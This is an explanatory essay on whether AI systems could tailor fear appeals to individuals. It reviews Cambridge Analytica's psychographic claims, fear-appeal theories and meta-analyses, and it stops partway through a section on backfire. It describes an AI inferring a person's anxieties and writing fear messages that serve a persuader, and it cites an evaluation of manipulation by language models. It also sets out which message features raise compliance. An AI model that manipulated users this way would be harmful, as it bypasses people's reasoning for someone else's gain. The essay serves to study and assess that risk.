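# AI that tailors fear appeals to individuals: how much it could raise compliance, and how to test it

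## What the worry is and what it assumes

A fear appeal is a message that describes a danger to its recipient and recommends an action to avoid it. Health agencies, insurers, advertisers and political campaigns all use fear appeals. The worry is that language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, might work out what someone is anxious about from what they write, compose a fear appeal to match within seconds, and so obtain far more compliance than an ordinary message does. Compliance means doing what the message asks, not just changing one's attitude or stating an intention to do it. This worry combines several claims. Psychologists have tested some of them in experiments since the 1950s and others hardly at all.

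### Fear appeals, threats, lies and warnings

Suppose a fire service writes to householders that smoke can kill a sleeping family within minutes, that houses as old as theirs catch fire more often than new ones, that a working alarm would wake them in time, and that testing an alarm takes one press of a button. This letter is a complete fear appeal because it covers the four components researchers distinguish: severity (how bad the danger is), susceptibility (how likely it is to strike the recipient), response efficacy (the belief that the recommended action would prevent the harm) and self-efficacy (the belief that one can carry it out). The service could print the same claims beside a picture of an alarm or a child's burnt-out bedroom. The bedroom picture raises the depicted fear, meaning how frightening the content is. Depicted fear is separate from how afraid a given householder feels,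 so the more frightening picture may not make that person more afraid.

Extortion is a coercive threat, not a fear appeal, even when it is frightening. "Pay me or I will burn your house down" links a danger to an action, as a fear appeal does, but the speaker is the source of the harm and can call it off, so the target needs no beliefs about fires and alarms. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, describes coercion as forcibly restricting a person's choices.

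A fear appeal may or may not be deceptive. Akbulut and colleagues define deception as deliberately causing false beliefs. They count it as a special case of manipulation, which they define as influence that bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason. The fire service would be deceiving the recipient if it had invented the point about old houses. If everything in the letter is true, it is an honest warning, because the danger is real, the sender describes its size accurately, and the action helps the recipient. Harder cases fall between deception and an honest warning. A persuader can choose a real danger because this particular person dreads it, dwell on it, and offer a remedy that mainly benefits the persuader, without writing a false sentence.

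Picking the danger to suit the person is a form of tailoring, which means fitting a message to what one knows or infers about an individual, as family doctors do every day. Psychological targeting is tailoring based on traits inferred from data. The traits usually come from the "Big Five" or OCEAN model of personality: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (roughly, how easily someone worries or gets upset). Around 2012, the psychologist Michal Kosinski and his colleagues at Cambridge University compared Facebook users' answers to personality questionnaires with the pages they had "liked". According to Grassegger and Krogerus (2017), in *Big Data and the Future of Democracy*, an average of 68 likes let the team tell Democrats from Republicans with 85 percent accuracy. The two journalists also pointed out that the method works in reverse, so whoever holds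 the data can search it for everyone with a given profile, and their first example was "all anxious fathers".

### Where the idea became public

The idea of frightening people according to their personality reached a wide audience on September 19, 2016, when Alexander Nix, chief executive of the data firm Cambridge Analytica, spoke at the Concordia Summit in New York. His session was called "The Power of Big Data and Psychographics". In *The Challenge of our Time*, Concordia's co-founder, Matthew Swift, calls it Nix's first major public appearance.

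Nix began with the example of a beach whose owner wants to keep strangers off. According to the translated transcript in prog.world's *The most successful and most scandalous Data Science project*, he said the owner can put up an informative sign or a sign about sharks, and that the shark sign appeals to a deeper motive. In Scientific American's *When the Big Lie Meets Big Data*, the statistician Peter Bruce objected that the shark sign is simply a lie. It is also an untailored fear appeal, since most swimmers fear sharks.

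Nix then said that the firm had surveyed hundreds of thousands of Americans and could use the results to predict the personality of every adult in the country, so it could present one policy in several ways. His example was gun rights. For a highly neurotic and conscientious audience, he proposed "the threat of a burglary—and the insurance policy of a gun" (quoted in Grassegger, 2016, another edition of the same article) and showed an intruder's hand smashing a window. For closed and agreeable people, the slide showed a man and a child out shooting ducks at sunset.

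Nix's only evidence was that support for Senator Ted Cruz, the firm's client in the Republican presidential primaries, had risen from under 5 percent to over 35. That rise doesn't show what the advertisements did, because candidates gain support in primaries for many reasons and Nix gave no results for similar voters who hadn't received the personality-based messages. He also didn't report separate results for the burglary picture and the one with ducks. His worked example didn't favor a fear appeal, since the roughly 45,000 persuadable voters he picked out on a chart for the Iowa caucuses had a profile low in neuroticism. He then narrowed the search to one man, described on the slide as "very low in neuroticism", for whom the burglary picture was wrong by the firm's own scheme. Mother Jones found that the man lived in North Carolina, a thousand miles from Iowa.

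Later accounts mostly weakened the claim. The company would not give Grassegger any proof that its campaign had worked, and after the article came out a spokesperson said that psychographics "was hardly used at all". An insider told The Spectator that the personality algorithm was an experiment the firm abandoned early because the results were disappointing. That remark is somewhat less credible because by then the firm was known for a scandal over Facebook data, which gave its former staff a reason to call the data useless. The ICO (2020), Britain's data protection regulator, had less reason to distort the story. Its investigators reviewed 700 terabytes of material and concluded that the models came mainly from off-the-shelf tools and that the firm's own staff had been uneasy about its leaders' public claims of influence. But the regulator was studying how the firm handled data and did not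 measure persuasion.

The intent is better documented than the effect. In the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2018), Nix defended the method to British MPs by saying that "presenting a fact that is underpinned by an emotion is not fearmongering". When the chair pressed him on the gun advertisement, he agreed that the emotion was fear.

### The five steps

Nix's messages needed human writers. Bruce predicted in Scientific American that machine learning would gradually replace them, and by 2024 a University of Bristol group had asked ChatGPT to rewrite public health messages for people high or low in openness. The model obliged, and the group warned in Scientific American's *Political Ads Tailored to Voters’ Personalities Could Transform the Electoral Landscape* that such tools had sharply cut the cost of targeting. A chatbot can also hold a conversation, which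 Nix's advertisements could not. With that added, the worry amounts to a chain of five steps:

1. Infer what a particular person is anxious about.
2. Write a danger that fits the anxiety.
3. Recommend, as the way out, an action that serves the persuader.
4. Adapt to the person's replies.
5. Repeat across many people.

Compliance will rise only if the system infers the right anxiety. A high neuroticism score identifies someone who worries a good deal. Nix's example assumes that such a person also worries about burglars, which does not follow. A chatbot may be able to infer the right anxiety more easily, because users sometimes tell it what troubles them. A message tailored to the wrong profile, known as false tailoring, may persuade less than a generic one. If the system guesses right for a share *q* of people, gains *g* when it is right and loses *l* when it is wrong, the average gain is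 *qg* − (1 − *q*)*l*. With invented figures of 60 percent right guesses, a gain of 5 percentage points and a loss of 3, the average gain is 1.8 points, little more than a third of the gain from right guesses alone.

The danger, in turn, has to change a belief that still has room to change. A person who already expects burglars learns little from a picture of a broken window. A plateau is the point beyond which more depicted fear or more tailoring adds no compliance, and an anxious person might start out close to it.

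The persuader's own interest can make the recommended action less convincing. The recipient has to believe that the action would avert the danger and that he or she can manage it. Otherwise, it is easier to reduce the fear by avoiding, denying or disparaging the message, which leaves the danger where it was. Theorists call this fear control, as opposed to danger control. The appeal has backfired if the persuader ends up worse off than with a weaker message or none. A fire service can easily recommend a convincing action, because alarms do wake people. Someone who starts from the action he wants and works backwards to a danger may find no convincing link between them. Nix's burglar is a passable argument for buying a gun but a much weaker one for voting for Ted Cruz, since the vote protects the household only through an election, a policy and then a purchase.

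Adaptation helps only if the user's replies contain usable information, the system interprets them correctly, and the user stays in the conversation. Under those conditions, the system could correct a bad first guess, for example by switching from burglary to illness when the user seems unconcerned about burglary. Each further turn also gives the user another chance to notice the pressure or ask someone else.

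Repeating a method on more people raises the number who comply, but not the rate. A method that moves one person in a hundred moves 10,000 in a million, provided that the messages stay cheap and neither platforms nor friends step in. AI could therefore matter a great deal by lowering costs, even if its effect per person is no larger than a human writer's. A single well-aimed letter can also work without adaptation or repetition, but not if the inference, the danger or the recommendation fails.

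### Dividing the effect and measuring it

Suppose that an AI-tailored fear appeal does beat a plain informative message. Part of the gain may come from fear, part from tailoring and part from the AI. Write *P* for the compliance rate after a plain message, *F* after a generic fear appeal, *H* after a fear appeal that a human has tailored, and *A* after one that an AI has tailored. Then

*A* − *P* = (*F* − *P*) + (*H* − *F*) + (*A* − *H*)

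From left to right, the brackets give the effect of adding fear to a plain message, the further effect of tailoring the fear appeal, and the further effect of using AI instead of humans to tailor it. The alarming claim is about the total, but an experiment typically estimates only one bracket. The equation is exact only if one experiment tests all four messages on the same kind of people and counts the same action, so adding brackets from separate studies gives an approximation.

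The effects of tailoring and fear can also be hard to separate. In the Bristol group's published example, the original advertisement called for vaccines to be available to everyone, everywhere. ChatGPT's version for people low in openness opened with "Protect yourself and your family." Tailoring had added a suggestion of danger, so fear would arguably account for some of any gain from such a message.

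Each bracket is a comparison, so it needs a control group that receives the comparison message instead. The people in both groups should be as similar as possible, ideally through random assignment. The meaning of a result depends on what the control group received. In experiments by Akbulut and colleagues with 10,101 participants, some people talked to a model that argued for one side, while the control group turned over static information cards that also favored one side. The difference between the groups measures what the conversation added to slanted text, but not the effect of the slant itself. The researchers separately measured how often a model uses manipulative tactics (its propensity) and how far people's beliefs or actions change after the exchange (its persuasive effect). Propensity did not consistently predict success, so a model that often tries to frighten people may still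 influence few of them.

Studies measure outcomes on different scales, so researchers compare them using the effect size *d*, the difference between two group averages in standard deviations (the usual measure of how widely individuals spread around their average). If the group that receives a message averages 54 points and the control group 50, with a standard deviation of 20, then *d* is 0.2. If scores follow a bell curve, the average member of the message group scores higher than about 58 percent of the control group. For an action that people either take or do not take, one can convert *d* into a change in compliance by assuming that people act once an underlying inclination passes a threshold. On that assumption, a *d* of 0.2 raises a compliance rate of 20 percent to about 26 percent, and a *d* of 0.5 raises it to about 37 percent.

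A meta-analysis combines the effect sizes of many studies into a weighted average and reports how much the results vary. More precise studies, usually the larger ones, count for more. Pooling helps because a single small experiment can be far from the truth by chance, but it doesn't correct faults that the studies share. If journals publish striking results more readily than null ones, the average will be too high. If most experimenters asked people what they intended to do, the average will mainly reflect intentions. Some experimenters also compare a fear appeal with no message, while others compare it with a milder fear appeal, so analysts have to separate the two comparisons to estimate either effect.

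## Theories of how fear leads to action or to defence

Frightened people may deal with the danger, or they may find an easier way to stop feeling afraid. Psychologists have proposed several theories about which they will do, and the theories differ on whether warning a person about a danger chosen for them would increase or reduce compliance.

### Fear as a drive

The argument over whether fear leads to action or to defence began with a 1953 experiment by Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach. They prepared three versions of a 15-minute illustrated lecture on dental hygiene, all with the same facts about decay and the same advice. The strong version emphasised pain, disease and bodily damage, the moderate one described these dangers matter-of-factly, and the minimal one rarely mentioned them. They divided 200 Connecticut high-school students into four groups. Three groups heard one version each,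 and a control group heard a lecture about the human eye. All the students filled in questionnaires a week before the lecture, immediately after it and a week later.

According to William Allen's abstract in *Attitude and Opinion Change*, students learned the facts equally well from all three versions of the lecture. Those who heard the strong version found it the most interesting but also disliked it the most. Their dental habits did not change significantly, while the group that heard the minimal version followed the advice best. The minimal group also best resisted arguments against the lecture that the researchers presented a week later.

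Janis and Feshbach attributed the result to tension that the strong lecture had created and its advice had not removed, which gave the students a motive to ignore the danger or play it down. *Appeal to Fear in Health Care* lists the defensive reactions they identified: not paying attention, becoming hostile to the communicator, and avoiding the subject by forgetting or denying it.

In the drive model, fear is an unpleasant state, like thirst, and people learn to do whatever reduces it. They adopt the advice in a message if following it brings relief, but turn to denial if nothing else does. Because the fall in fear is the reward, a message has to raise fear and then lower it in the same person.

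Shen and Dillard (2014), in *Threat, Fear, and Persuasion*, noted that researchers had hardly tested this, because most measured fear only once, after the message. They reanalyzed an experiment in which students reported their fear before a message about influenza, after its description of the danger, and after its advice to get a free vaccination. A rise followed by a fall predicted a more favorable attitude to vaccination. The pattern held among students who were relatively afraid of needles but not reliably among the rest, whose fear rose and then barely declined. Peak fear separately predicted the intention to get vaccinated. The experiment did not randomly assign students to different patterns of fear, so those whose fear rose and then fell may already have been more inclined to accept the advice.

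Boster and Mongeau (1984), in *Fear-Arousing Persuasive Messages*, reduced the simplest version of the drive model to two links. If *x* is how frightening the message is, *y* how afraid the recipient feels and *z* how far the recipient accepts the advice, the correlations multiply:

*r*(*xz*) = *r*(*xy*) × *r*(*yz*)

Across 40 studies, the correlation between how frightening a message's content was and how much fear people felt averaged 0.36, which is moderate. If felt fear correlated with acceptance at 0.5, frightening content would correlate with acceptance at 0.18, the product of the two. Tailoring would strengthen the first correlation by choosing content that frightens the particular recipient, and raising it to 0.5 would lift the product to 0.25. But a rival account, which Boster and Mongeau call the resistance explanation, makes the second correlation negative, because frightened people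 stop listening. If it were −0.5, the same improvement in tailoring would take the product from −0.18 to −0.25, reducing acceptance further.

### Too little fear and too much

Janis came to think that acceptance of advice rises with fear up to a point and then falls, forming an upside-down U. In his 1967 account, people with little fear reassure themselves and do nothing, people with a great deal become preoccupied and defensive, and people in between are alert enough to take sensible advice.

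The dental experiment fits this curve only if all three lectures lay at or beyond the peak, since the mildest did best. *Psychic Defenses Against High Fear Appeals* cites an experiment with the opposite result, in which Howard Leventhal and his colleagues persuaded more Yale seniors to get free tetanus shots with a strong fear appeal than with a more moderate one. Janis could explain this by placing the peak elsewhere, since he held that its position depends on the content, the situation and the person, but that makes his theory hard to refute. Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, argue that a proper test needs at least three levels of depicted fear within one experiment, because one researcher's "moderate" may be another's "low."

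Janis's account implies that tailoring should fit the amount of fear to the person as well as the topic, which people who worry about AI tend to overlook. A system that knew the level of fear at which each person is most persuaded could do better than a standard message by frightening some people more and others less. If anxious people start nearer that level, a persuader who vividly describes the exact thing they dread is making a mistake, because the added fear can push them past it.

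In 1970 Kenneth Higbee proposed a version of the curve that is more favourable to the persuader. He suggested that the worse a danger sounds, the less likely people think it is, so a lurid message makes the danger seem more severe but loses that gain by making people feel less susceptible. Personal details could prevent that loss. For example, "Your street flooded in 2019" makes a catastrophic flood harder to dismiss as something that happens elsewhere.

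### Danger control and fear control

In 1970, Leventhal proposed that people respond to a threat through two processes, danger control and fear control. In danger control, they try to solve the problem by looking outward for information about the threat and what to do about it. In fear control, they turn their attention inward and try to calm the fear itself. The two processes can run in parallel and can interfere with each other. For example, someone who stops reading about skin cancer to feel less afraid also stops learning about sunscreen.

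The distinction has lasted, but the theory was a weak source of predictions. Boster and Mongeau quote Leventhal as saying that associations between fear and persuasion would be positive "for the most part." Shen and Dillard read the theory as predicting a negative association, because they take it to use fear only to explain why messages fail. Other researchers derived an upside-down U from it. Leventhal had not specified what determines which process prevails, so almost any result could be fitted to the theory afterwards.

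Ronald Rogers tried to supply the missing variables in 1975 with protection motivation theory. He moved attention from the emotion to people's beliefs about how severe the threat is, how susceptible they are to it, and how well the recommended response works (response efficacy). In his original version, these beliefs multiply to produce the motivation to protect oneself, so if any of them is zero, there is no motivation.

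The multiplication matters for tailoring because tailoring mainly raises susceptibility. In the textbook chapter *Fear Appeals*, Worthington recommends personal language to raise it, such as telling readers that "you" face a 40 percent chance of harm. If severity is 0.9, susceptibility 0.2 and response efficacy 0.8, each on a scale from 0 to 1, their product is 0.14. Raising susceptibility to 0.6 through tailoring triples the product to 0.43. If response efficacy is 0.1 instead, the product also triples, but only from 0.02 to 0.05. A persuader would therefore gain almost nothing from knowing what a person fears if that person doubts that the recommended action works.

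Rogers's later evidence went against multiplication. In *Attitude Change and Information Integration in Fear Appeals* (1985), he gave 89 undergraduates information about a hypothetical danger, asked whether they would adopt the recommended response, and found that the components added together. If the three beliefs above count equally and simply average, raising susceptibility from 0.2 to 0.6 adds 0.13 to motivation whether the remedy is good or bad. This is the more worrying result because it removes the protection that a weak remedy seemed to give. However, the students were stating intentions about an invented danger, and people who are actually frightened may combine these beliefs differently.

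Rogers's 1983 revision of the theory, as Newcastle University's *Protection Motivation Theory* describes it, added self-efficacy, the rewards of carrying on as before, and the costs of the recommended action. *Protection Motivation and Self-Efficacy* (Maddux and Rogers, 1983) tested self-efficacy in an experiment with 153 undergraduate smokers. The smokers read invented essays that varied how likely and how serious smoking-related illness was, how much quitting would help, and how able smokers were to control the habit. Higher probability of illness, a more effective remedy and greater self-efficacy each strengthened intentions. The effect of self-efficacy depended on two of the other components, which would not happen if the components simply added together. Rogers's own work therefore left open whether tailoring can make up for a weak remedy.

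The additions also show a second way to tailor, which is to recommend the action a person would find least burdensome instead of making the danger more personal. For example, a smoker who hates clinics might accept a phone app. This could be the better use of personal information when someone already believes in the danger.

Natascha de Hoog and her colleagues later developed the stage model, in which severity changes attitudes while susceptibility changes intentions and behavior. If so, susceptibility, which tailoring targets, is the factor that matters for compliance. But a message may need little tailoring to convey it. Tannenbaum and colleagues illustrate high susceptibility with a breast-cancer message that gives the risk as one woman in fourteen and then adds that the reader runs that risk too. Because that message is the same for every reader, an AI system has to outperform it, not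 just a table of statistics.

### Witte's two appraisals

Kim Witte combined these ideas in the extended parallel process model, published in 1992 in *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals*. She kept Leventhal's two processes and used the beliefs in Rogers's theory to predict which would take over. *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (Witte, 1995) lays out the sequence.

The recipient first judges whether the threat is serious and could happen to them. If they decide it isn't or couldn't, the message has no effect. Otherwise they become afraid and judge efficacy, meaning whether the recommended action would work and whether they could do it. People who believe both turn to danger control and are likely to accept the advice. Those who doubt either one turn to fear control, and they avoid the subject, deny the danger or resent the message. Both responses are stronger when the perceived threat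 is greater.

For example, a retired woman named Ruth worries about losing her savings. Her bank writes that fraudsters phone customers, pose as bank staff and talk them into transferring their money. It recommends a setting that holds any transfer to a new recipient for 24 hours.

- **High threat, high efficacy.** Ruth had a suspicious call last month. She thinks a day's delay would give her time to ask her daughter, and the setting takes two taps. She switches it on.
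- **High threat, low efficacy.** She had the same call, but she has read that fraudsters simply coach their victims to turn the delay off, and she can't find the setting anyway. She deletes the bank's next message unread and tells herself that only gullible people get caught.
- **Low threat, high efficacy.** Ruth's money is locked in a fixed-term account, and what she worries about is inflation. She could easily change the setting, but she sees no reason to.
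- **Low threat, low efficacy.** Her money is locked away and she can't find the setting. She does nothing here either, and clearer instructions would not help, because she never got as far as considering them.

The low-threat cases show how a system can correctly infer a person's anxiety and still produce an ineffective appeal. In Ruth's case, it would correctly infer that she fears for her savings but misidentify what she thinks might take them.

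Witte illustrates the same problem with radon, a gas that seeps into houses and causes lung cancer. In 1988 the US authorities said that 80 million households should test for it. The tests were cheap and simple, but few people responded, because the public greatly underestimated how serious radon is and tended to think their own homes had less of it than average. People who believed their house probably had a serious problem were more inclined to test. Tailoring is promising in cases like this, where the remedy is easy and people underrate their own risk. However, a message about their own house would also have to convince them that radon is dangerous.

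Ruth's situation is less favorable because she is already worried. Witte uses the term "critical point" for the level at which perceived threat begins to exceed perceived efficacy. Someone with complete confidence in the remedy never reaches it, so more threat keeps producing more acceptance, while someone with no confidence reaches it immediately. With moderate confidence, acceptance rises as the threat grows and then gives way to avoidance.

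Suppose that customers rate threat and efficacy on comparable scales from 1 to 7, and that Ruth and a calm customer both rate the efficacy of the delay at 5. He rates the threat at 3, and she rates it at 4.5. They receive the same tailored message, which adds 1.5 points of threat. His threat rating rises to 4.5, still below his critical point, and he is more motivated than before. Ruth's rises to 6, past her critical point, and she stops cooperating. If the bank also offered to switch on the delay for her over the phone, and her efficacy rating rose to 6.5, the same threat would lead her to act.

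Witte proposed measuring people's perceived threat and perceived efficacy beforehand, then subtracting the threat score from the efficacy score. In her worked example, a person scores 22 on four questions about the threat of AIDS and 7 on four questions about the efficacy of condoms. The result is −15, which predicts fear control. Another person with the same threat score and an efficacy score of 23 gets +1, which predicts danger control. She advised communicators to stress efficacy to people in fear control, who are already frightened enough, and to mention the continuing threat as well to people in danger control.

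Witte's advice amounts to a different kind of tailoring from the one people worry AI will do. A system that followed it would focus on the remedy when it detected intense anxiety, and the resulting message might not look like a scare tactic.

The formula is less well supported than the advice. In Witte's first pilot study, 40 students read a message about AIDS and answered questions about it. Those with positive values had significantly better attitudes to condoms, but the difference in their intentions could easily have been chance. Those with negative values reported more avoidance and felt more manipulated. All these answers came from one questionnaire, so a student might have rated condoms ineffective because they disliked them. Witte also standardized the scores in the studies, so a value of zero meant that a student's efficacy score was as high as their threat score *relative to the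 other students*. About half of any group will therefore score above zero and half below, however frightened the group is. Witte called the results preliminary.

Tannenbaum and colleagues separate two claims that people often conflate when they cite the model. The strong claim is that a fear appeal without any statement about efficacy backfires. The weak claim is that it works, but less well than one with such a statement. A persuader who goes past Ruth's critical point would make her less likely to comply if the strong claim is true, but would only waste some effort if the weak one is.

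### When the recipient notices the targeting

Recipients judge the sender as well as the danger and the remedy. According to Jack Brehm's 1966 theory of reactance, when people sense that someone is trying to take away a choice they regard as their own, they want it back. They may restore it by refusing, by doing the opposite or by turning against the sender. The reaction is stronger when the choice is more important to them and when the pressure is heavier.

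Witte includes reactance in her model, and measured it by asking students whether the AIDS message had tried to manipulate their feelings. But she treats it as a response to being frightened and seeing no way to avoid the danger, so a better remedy should reduce it. Brehm attributes reactance to the pressure to comply. Ruth could be fully confident about the 24-hour delay and still resent a fourth message telling her that she must switch it on today. Insisting harder on the remedy would make her resentment worse.

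Marian Friestad and Peter Wright's persuasion knowledge model, from 1994, holds that people learn over a lifetime how salespeople and advertisers operate, and use that knowledge to interpret attempts to persuade them. When they recognize a tactic, its meaning changes for them. A question about your children sounds friendly until you realize that the person asking sells life insurance, and then you start to assess it as a tactic. People don't always resist a tactic they recognize, since they also consider whether it is fair. Most patients, for example, don't mind a doctor who brings up their family history. Recognizing a tactic also takes attention and some reason for suspicion, and someone who is alarmed may have little of either.

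Both theories imply that the visibility of tailoring matters separately from its accuracy. When an advertiser shows one household the burglary picture and another the duck hunt, neither has much to notice. A chatbot that mentions burglars just after a user says they have slept badly since a break-in is using better information, but it is also revealing that it uses it. More accurate tailoring may therefore be more visible, which would cap the gain long before the system runs out of things to infer. The cap would be higher for a chatbot that users regard as an adviser, because they might take the same remark as attentiveness.

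### Rival predictions

The table's predictions are for tailoring that makes a danger feel more personal but does not change the recommended action. Leventhal's theory has no row because it does not yield a fixed prediction.

| Theory | Effect of making the danger more personal | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Drive model | More compliance if the advice then brings the fear down | Fear that rises and falls works no better than fear that stays high |
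| Janis's curve | More compliance up to a personal peak, less beyond it | Compliance keeps rising up to the most frightening messages in use |
| Protection motivation, multiplying (1975) | Large gain with a convincing remedy, almost none with a weak one | Equal gains with both remedies |
| Protection motivation, adding (Rogers's 1985 result) | The same gain with either remedy | Gains that shrink when the remedy is weak |
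| Extended parallel process model | Gain while efficacy exceeds threat, backfire once threat exceeds efficacy | Strong threats without a convincing remedy still raise compliance |
| Reactance and persuasion knowledge | Gain shrinks or reverses when the recipient sees the targeting as pressure or as an unfair tactic | People who notice such targeting comply as much as people who don't |

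## Experiments on fear messages: average effect, plateau and the dispute over backfire

The theories disagree most about very frightening messages and about recipients who doubt the remedy. Experimenters have studied both much less than ordinary fear appeals, so the average effect is better established than the effect in these two cases.

### The average effect

Tannenbaum and colleagues collected experiments, up to February 2015, in which one group received a more frightening message than another and the researchers measured attitudes, intentions or behavior. The 127 reports they kept, out of 430, covered 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. The participants' average age was 23, two-thirds were women, and 145 of the samples were university students.

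For each sample, the team compared the most frightening message with the least frightening alternative. They used a group that received no message if the experiment had one, otherwise a group that received a neutral message, and otherwise one that received a milder fear appeal. They averaged all the outcomes measured in each sample into one effect size. The overall effect was *d* = 0.29, with a 95 percent confidence interval (roughly, the range of averages that fits the data) from 0.22 to 0.35. On the same threshold assumption as before, an effect of this size raises a compliance rate of 20 percent to about 29 percent.

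That conversion may overstate the effect on behavior, because the average includes attitudes and intentions, which are easier to change than actions. When the team analyzed behavior separately, messages that stressed both severity and susceptibility still had an effect (interval 0.24 to 0.63), although the experiments often relied on self-reports. The average also only approximates the effect of adding fear to a plain message, since comparisons with no message include the effect of the information itself, and comparisons with a milder fear appeal leave out part of fear's effect.

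In the University of Illinois' *There is something to fear* (2015), Dolores Albarracín, a member of the research team, called the effect small and warned against treating fear appeals as a panacea. She also said that a fear appeal "more than doubles the probability of change," but the average effect does not support that claim. By the formula the team used to convert between odds and *d*, an effect of 0.29 multiplies the odds of acting by about 1.7, which is too little to double the probability from any starting point.

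Missing studies do not seem to have inflated the average much. If journals had been rejecting null results, dissertations and conference papers should show smaller effects than journal articles, but the 22 samples from dissertations and conference papers averaged 0.32 and the 226 from journals averaged 0.28. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, estimated how much less likely researchers are to publish nonsignificant results and adjusted the average to compensate. Across 158 comparisons that measured intentions or behavior, the average was 0.25 before the correction and between 0.24 and 0.25 after it. (Their main analysis, which used a different model, gave 0.31.) Only 15 of the 158 comparisons came from their new search, so this does not independently confirm the 2015 result.

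The variation between studies is a bigger problem for predicting what a particular message will do. Tannenbaum and colleagues estimated that 85 percent of the variation in results reflected real differences between studies rather than chance. The effects ran from −1.57, among smokers in a 1966 experiment, to 3.01, in an unpublished dissertation on HPV vaccination. The published interval implies that the true effects have a standard deviation of almost 0.5. If they follow a bell curve around the average of 0.29, about a quarter of them fall below zero. That share is probably too high, because extreme results widen the estimated spread, and a result like 3.01 from 72 people is more likely to reflect some error or oddity than an extraordinarily powerful message. Bigsby and Albarracín attributed only 23 percent of the variation to real differences, but their figure appears to come from a model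 that had already allowed for differences between studies, so it isn't comparable with the 85 percent.

### Which fear appeals do better

Tannenbaum and colleagues also divided the samples by what the message contained, what it recommended and who received it.

| Type of sample | Average *d* | 95 percent interval | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message includes an efficacy statement | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 | 92 |
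| Message has no efficacy statement | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 | 154 |
| One-time action | 0.43 | 0.30 to 0.56 | 82 |
| Repeated action | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.29 | 166 |
| High susceptibility only | 0.43 | 0.08 to 0.79 | 20 |
| High severity only | 0.23 | 0.13 to 0.33 | 125 |
| High susceptibility and high severity | 0.39 | 0.28 to 0.50 | 78 |
| General population | 0.14 | 0.00 to 0.29 | 45 |
| University students | 0.34 | 0.24 to 0.43 | 145 |

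The team counted two averages as different only if their intervals did not overlap. By that rule, fear appeals worked better when they included a statement about response efficacy or self-efficacy, and when they asked for something people need do only once. The second finding favors many of the persuaders people worry about, because a fraudster or a campaign may need only one payment or one vote, while a health agency usually wants people to exercise or eat well for years.

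The figures for susceptibility look encouraging for tailoring, which is best at telling people that a danger applies to them. But only 20 samples tested messages that raised susceptibility without raising severity, and the interval for susceptibility is so wide that it contains the whole interval for severity. The comparisons are also between experiments with different topics and recommended actions. As Tannenbaum and colleagues point out, something else about the experiments could explain such differences.

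By the team's strict rule, the general population and university students do not differ either. But the gap of 0.20 is slightly more than twice its standard error, so a simple test of these two averages would count it as a real difference. The team examined ten such features of the studies, and one could easily show a gap this large by chance. The lower figure still matters for forecasts about the public, because an effect of 0.14 would raise compliance from 20 percent to only about 24 percent.

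Written messages did at least as well as pictures and videos (0.36 against 0.20, with overlapping intervals), so a system that produces only text has no obvious disadvantage. However, the recommended actions were mostly good for the recipient, and the messages were often public service announcements. Tannenbaum and colleagues suspected that people would respond less to a self-interested source, but the experiments varied too little to test this. About 80 percent of the messages in Bigsby and Albarracín's collection concerned health. The averages therefore describe well-meant advice better than attempts to sell someone a gun or win a vote.

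### Whether more fear helps

To test for a plateau, Tannenbaum and colleagues compared the most frightening message with the moderate one in 21 samples from experiments with at least three levels of depicted fear. The difference was *d* = −0.05, with an interval from −0.34 to 0.24. They concluded that making a moderately frightening message more frightening neither helps nor hurts. Because they had so few samples, they wanted further research to confirm this.

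The interval includes a gain of 0.24, nearly as large as the average effect of a fear appeal, and a loss of 0.34, which would cancel that effect. So the experiments have not shown that going from moderate to high fear helps, but they could easily have missed a worthwhile gain. To establish a ceiling, researchers would need an interval narrow enough to rule out such a gain. Narrowing it to 0.1 on either side of the estimate would take about 180 samples as varied as these 21.

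Even the sign of the estimate depends on one sample. In a 1965 experiment by Leventhal and his colleagues, the effect was −2.58 among the 59 people who had been vaccinated before, far outside the range of the other samples. A simple average of all 21 effects is −0.06 with that sample and +0.06 without it. Of the other 20 samples, nine favored high fear, nine favored moderate fear and two showed no difference.

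If there is a plateau, either the most frightening messages made people no more afraid than moderate ones did, or they did frighten people more but the extra fear had no benefit. Tannenbaum and colleagues could not tell which. If gruesome content has simply stopped adding to a general audience's fear, tailoring might still get past the plateau, because a danger chosen for the individual might frighten that person more. But if people are already as motivated as fear can make them, choosing the danger more accurately will not help.

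The evidence on felt fear makes the second possibility more plausible but does not settle the question. In the 71 samples where experimenters asked people how afraid they were, fear appeals raised felt fear by *d* = 1.00 (interval 0.83 to 1.18), which means the average recipient was more afraid than 84 percent of the comparison group. The same samples averaged only *d* = 0.30 on attitudes, intentions and behavior. Messages written for a whole audience therefore already frighten people quite effectively, but most of that effect does not carry over to what people think, intend or do.

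If tailoring raised felt fear by a further 0.5 and outcomes rose in the same proportion as before, outcomes would improve by 0.15, or by less if there is a plateau. The proportion is only a rough guide, because experimenters did not randomly assign people to feel a given amount of fear, and the messages may have worked partly through disgust or anger. Experimenters also tend to ask about fear immediately after the message, when its effect is easiest to detect. But on these figures, a persuader has more to gain from making the recommended action convincing than from frightening people more.

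*The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior*, a meta-analysis of experiments from 1990 to 2011, discusses one explanation for the gap. The psychologist Roy Baumeister and his colleagues argue that emotions seldom cause behavior directly and serve mainly as feedback. A driver who gets a fright while overtaking dangerously may resolve never to overtake near a bend, and that rule then guides later driving. If they are right, fear of burglars does not in itself incline someone to buy a gun, fit a lock or move house, so the persuader has to connect the fear to one of these actions.

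All these figures compare different people who saw different messages. Bigsby and Albarracín cite newer studies that tracked fear within the same person and found a curved relation between fear and persuasion, whereas comparisons between people had suggested a straight line. There were too few of these studies to pool. They are more relevant to chatbots than to posters, because a chatbot that becomes more alarming during a conversation changes one person's level of fear.

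### The dispute over backfire

Institutions that write warnings disagree about whether to frighten people. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favors fear appeals, while the Drug Free Action Alliance believes they don't work. Researchers disagree too, partly because some treat a defensive reaction as a failure and others look only at whether people comply.

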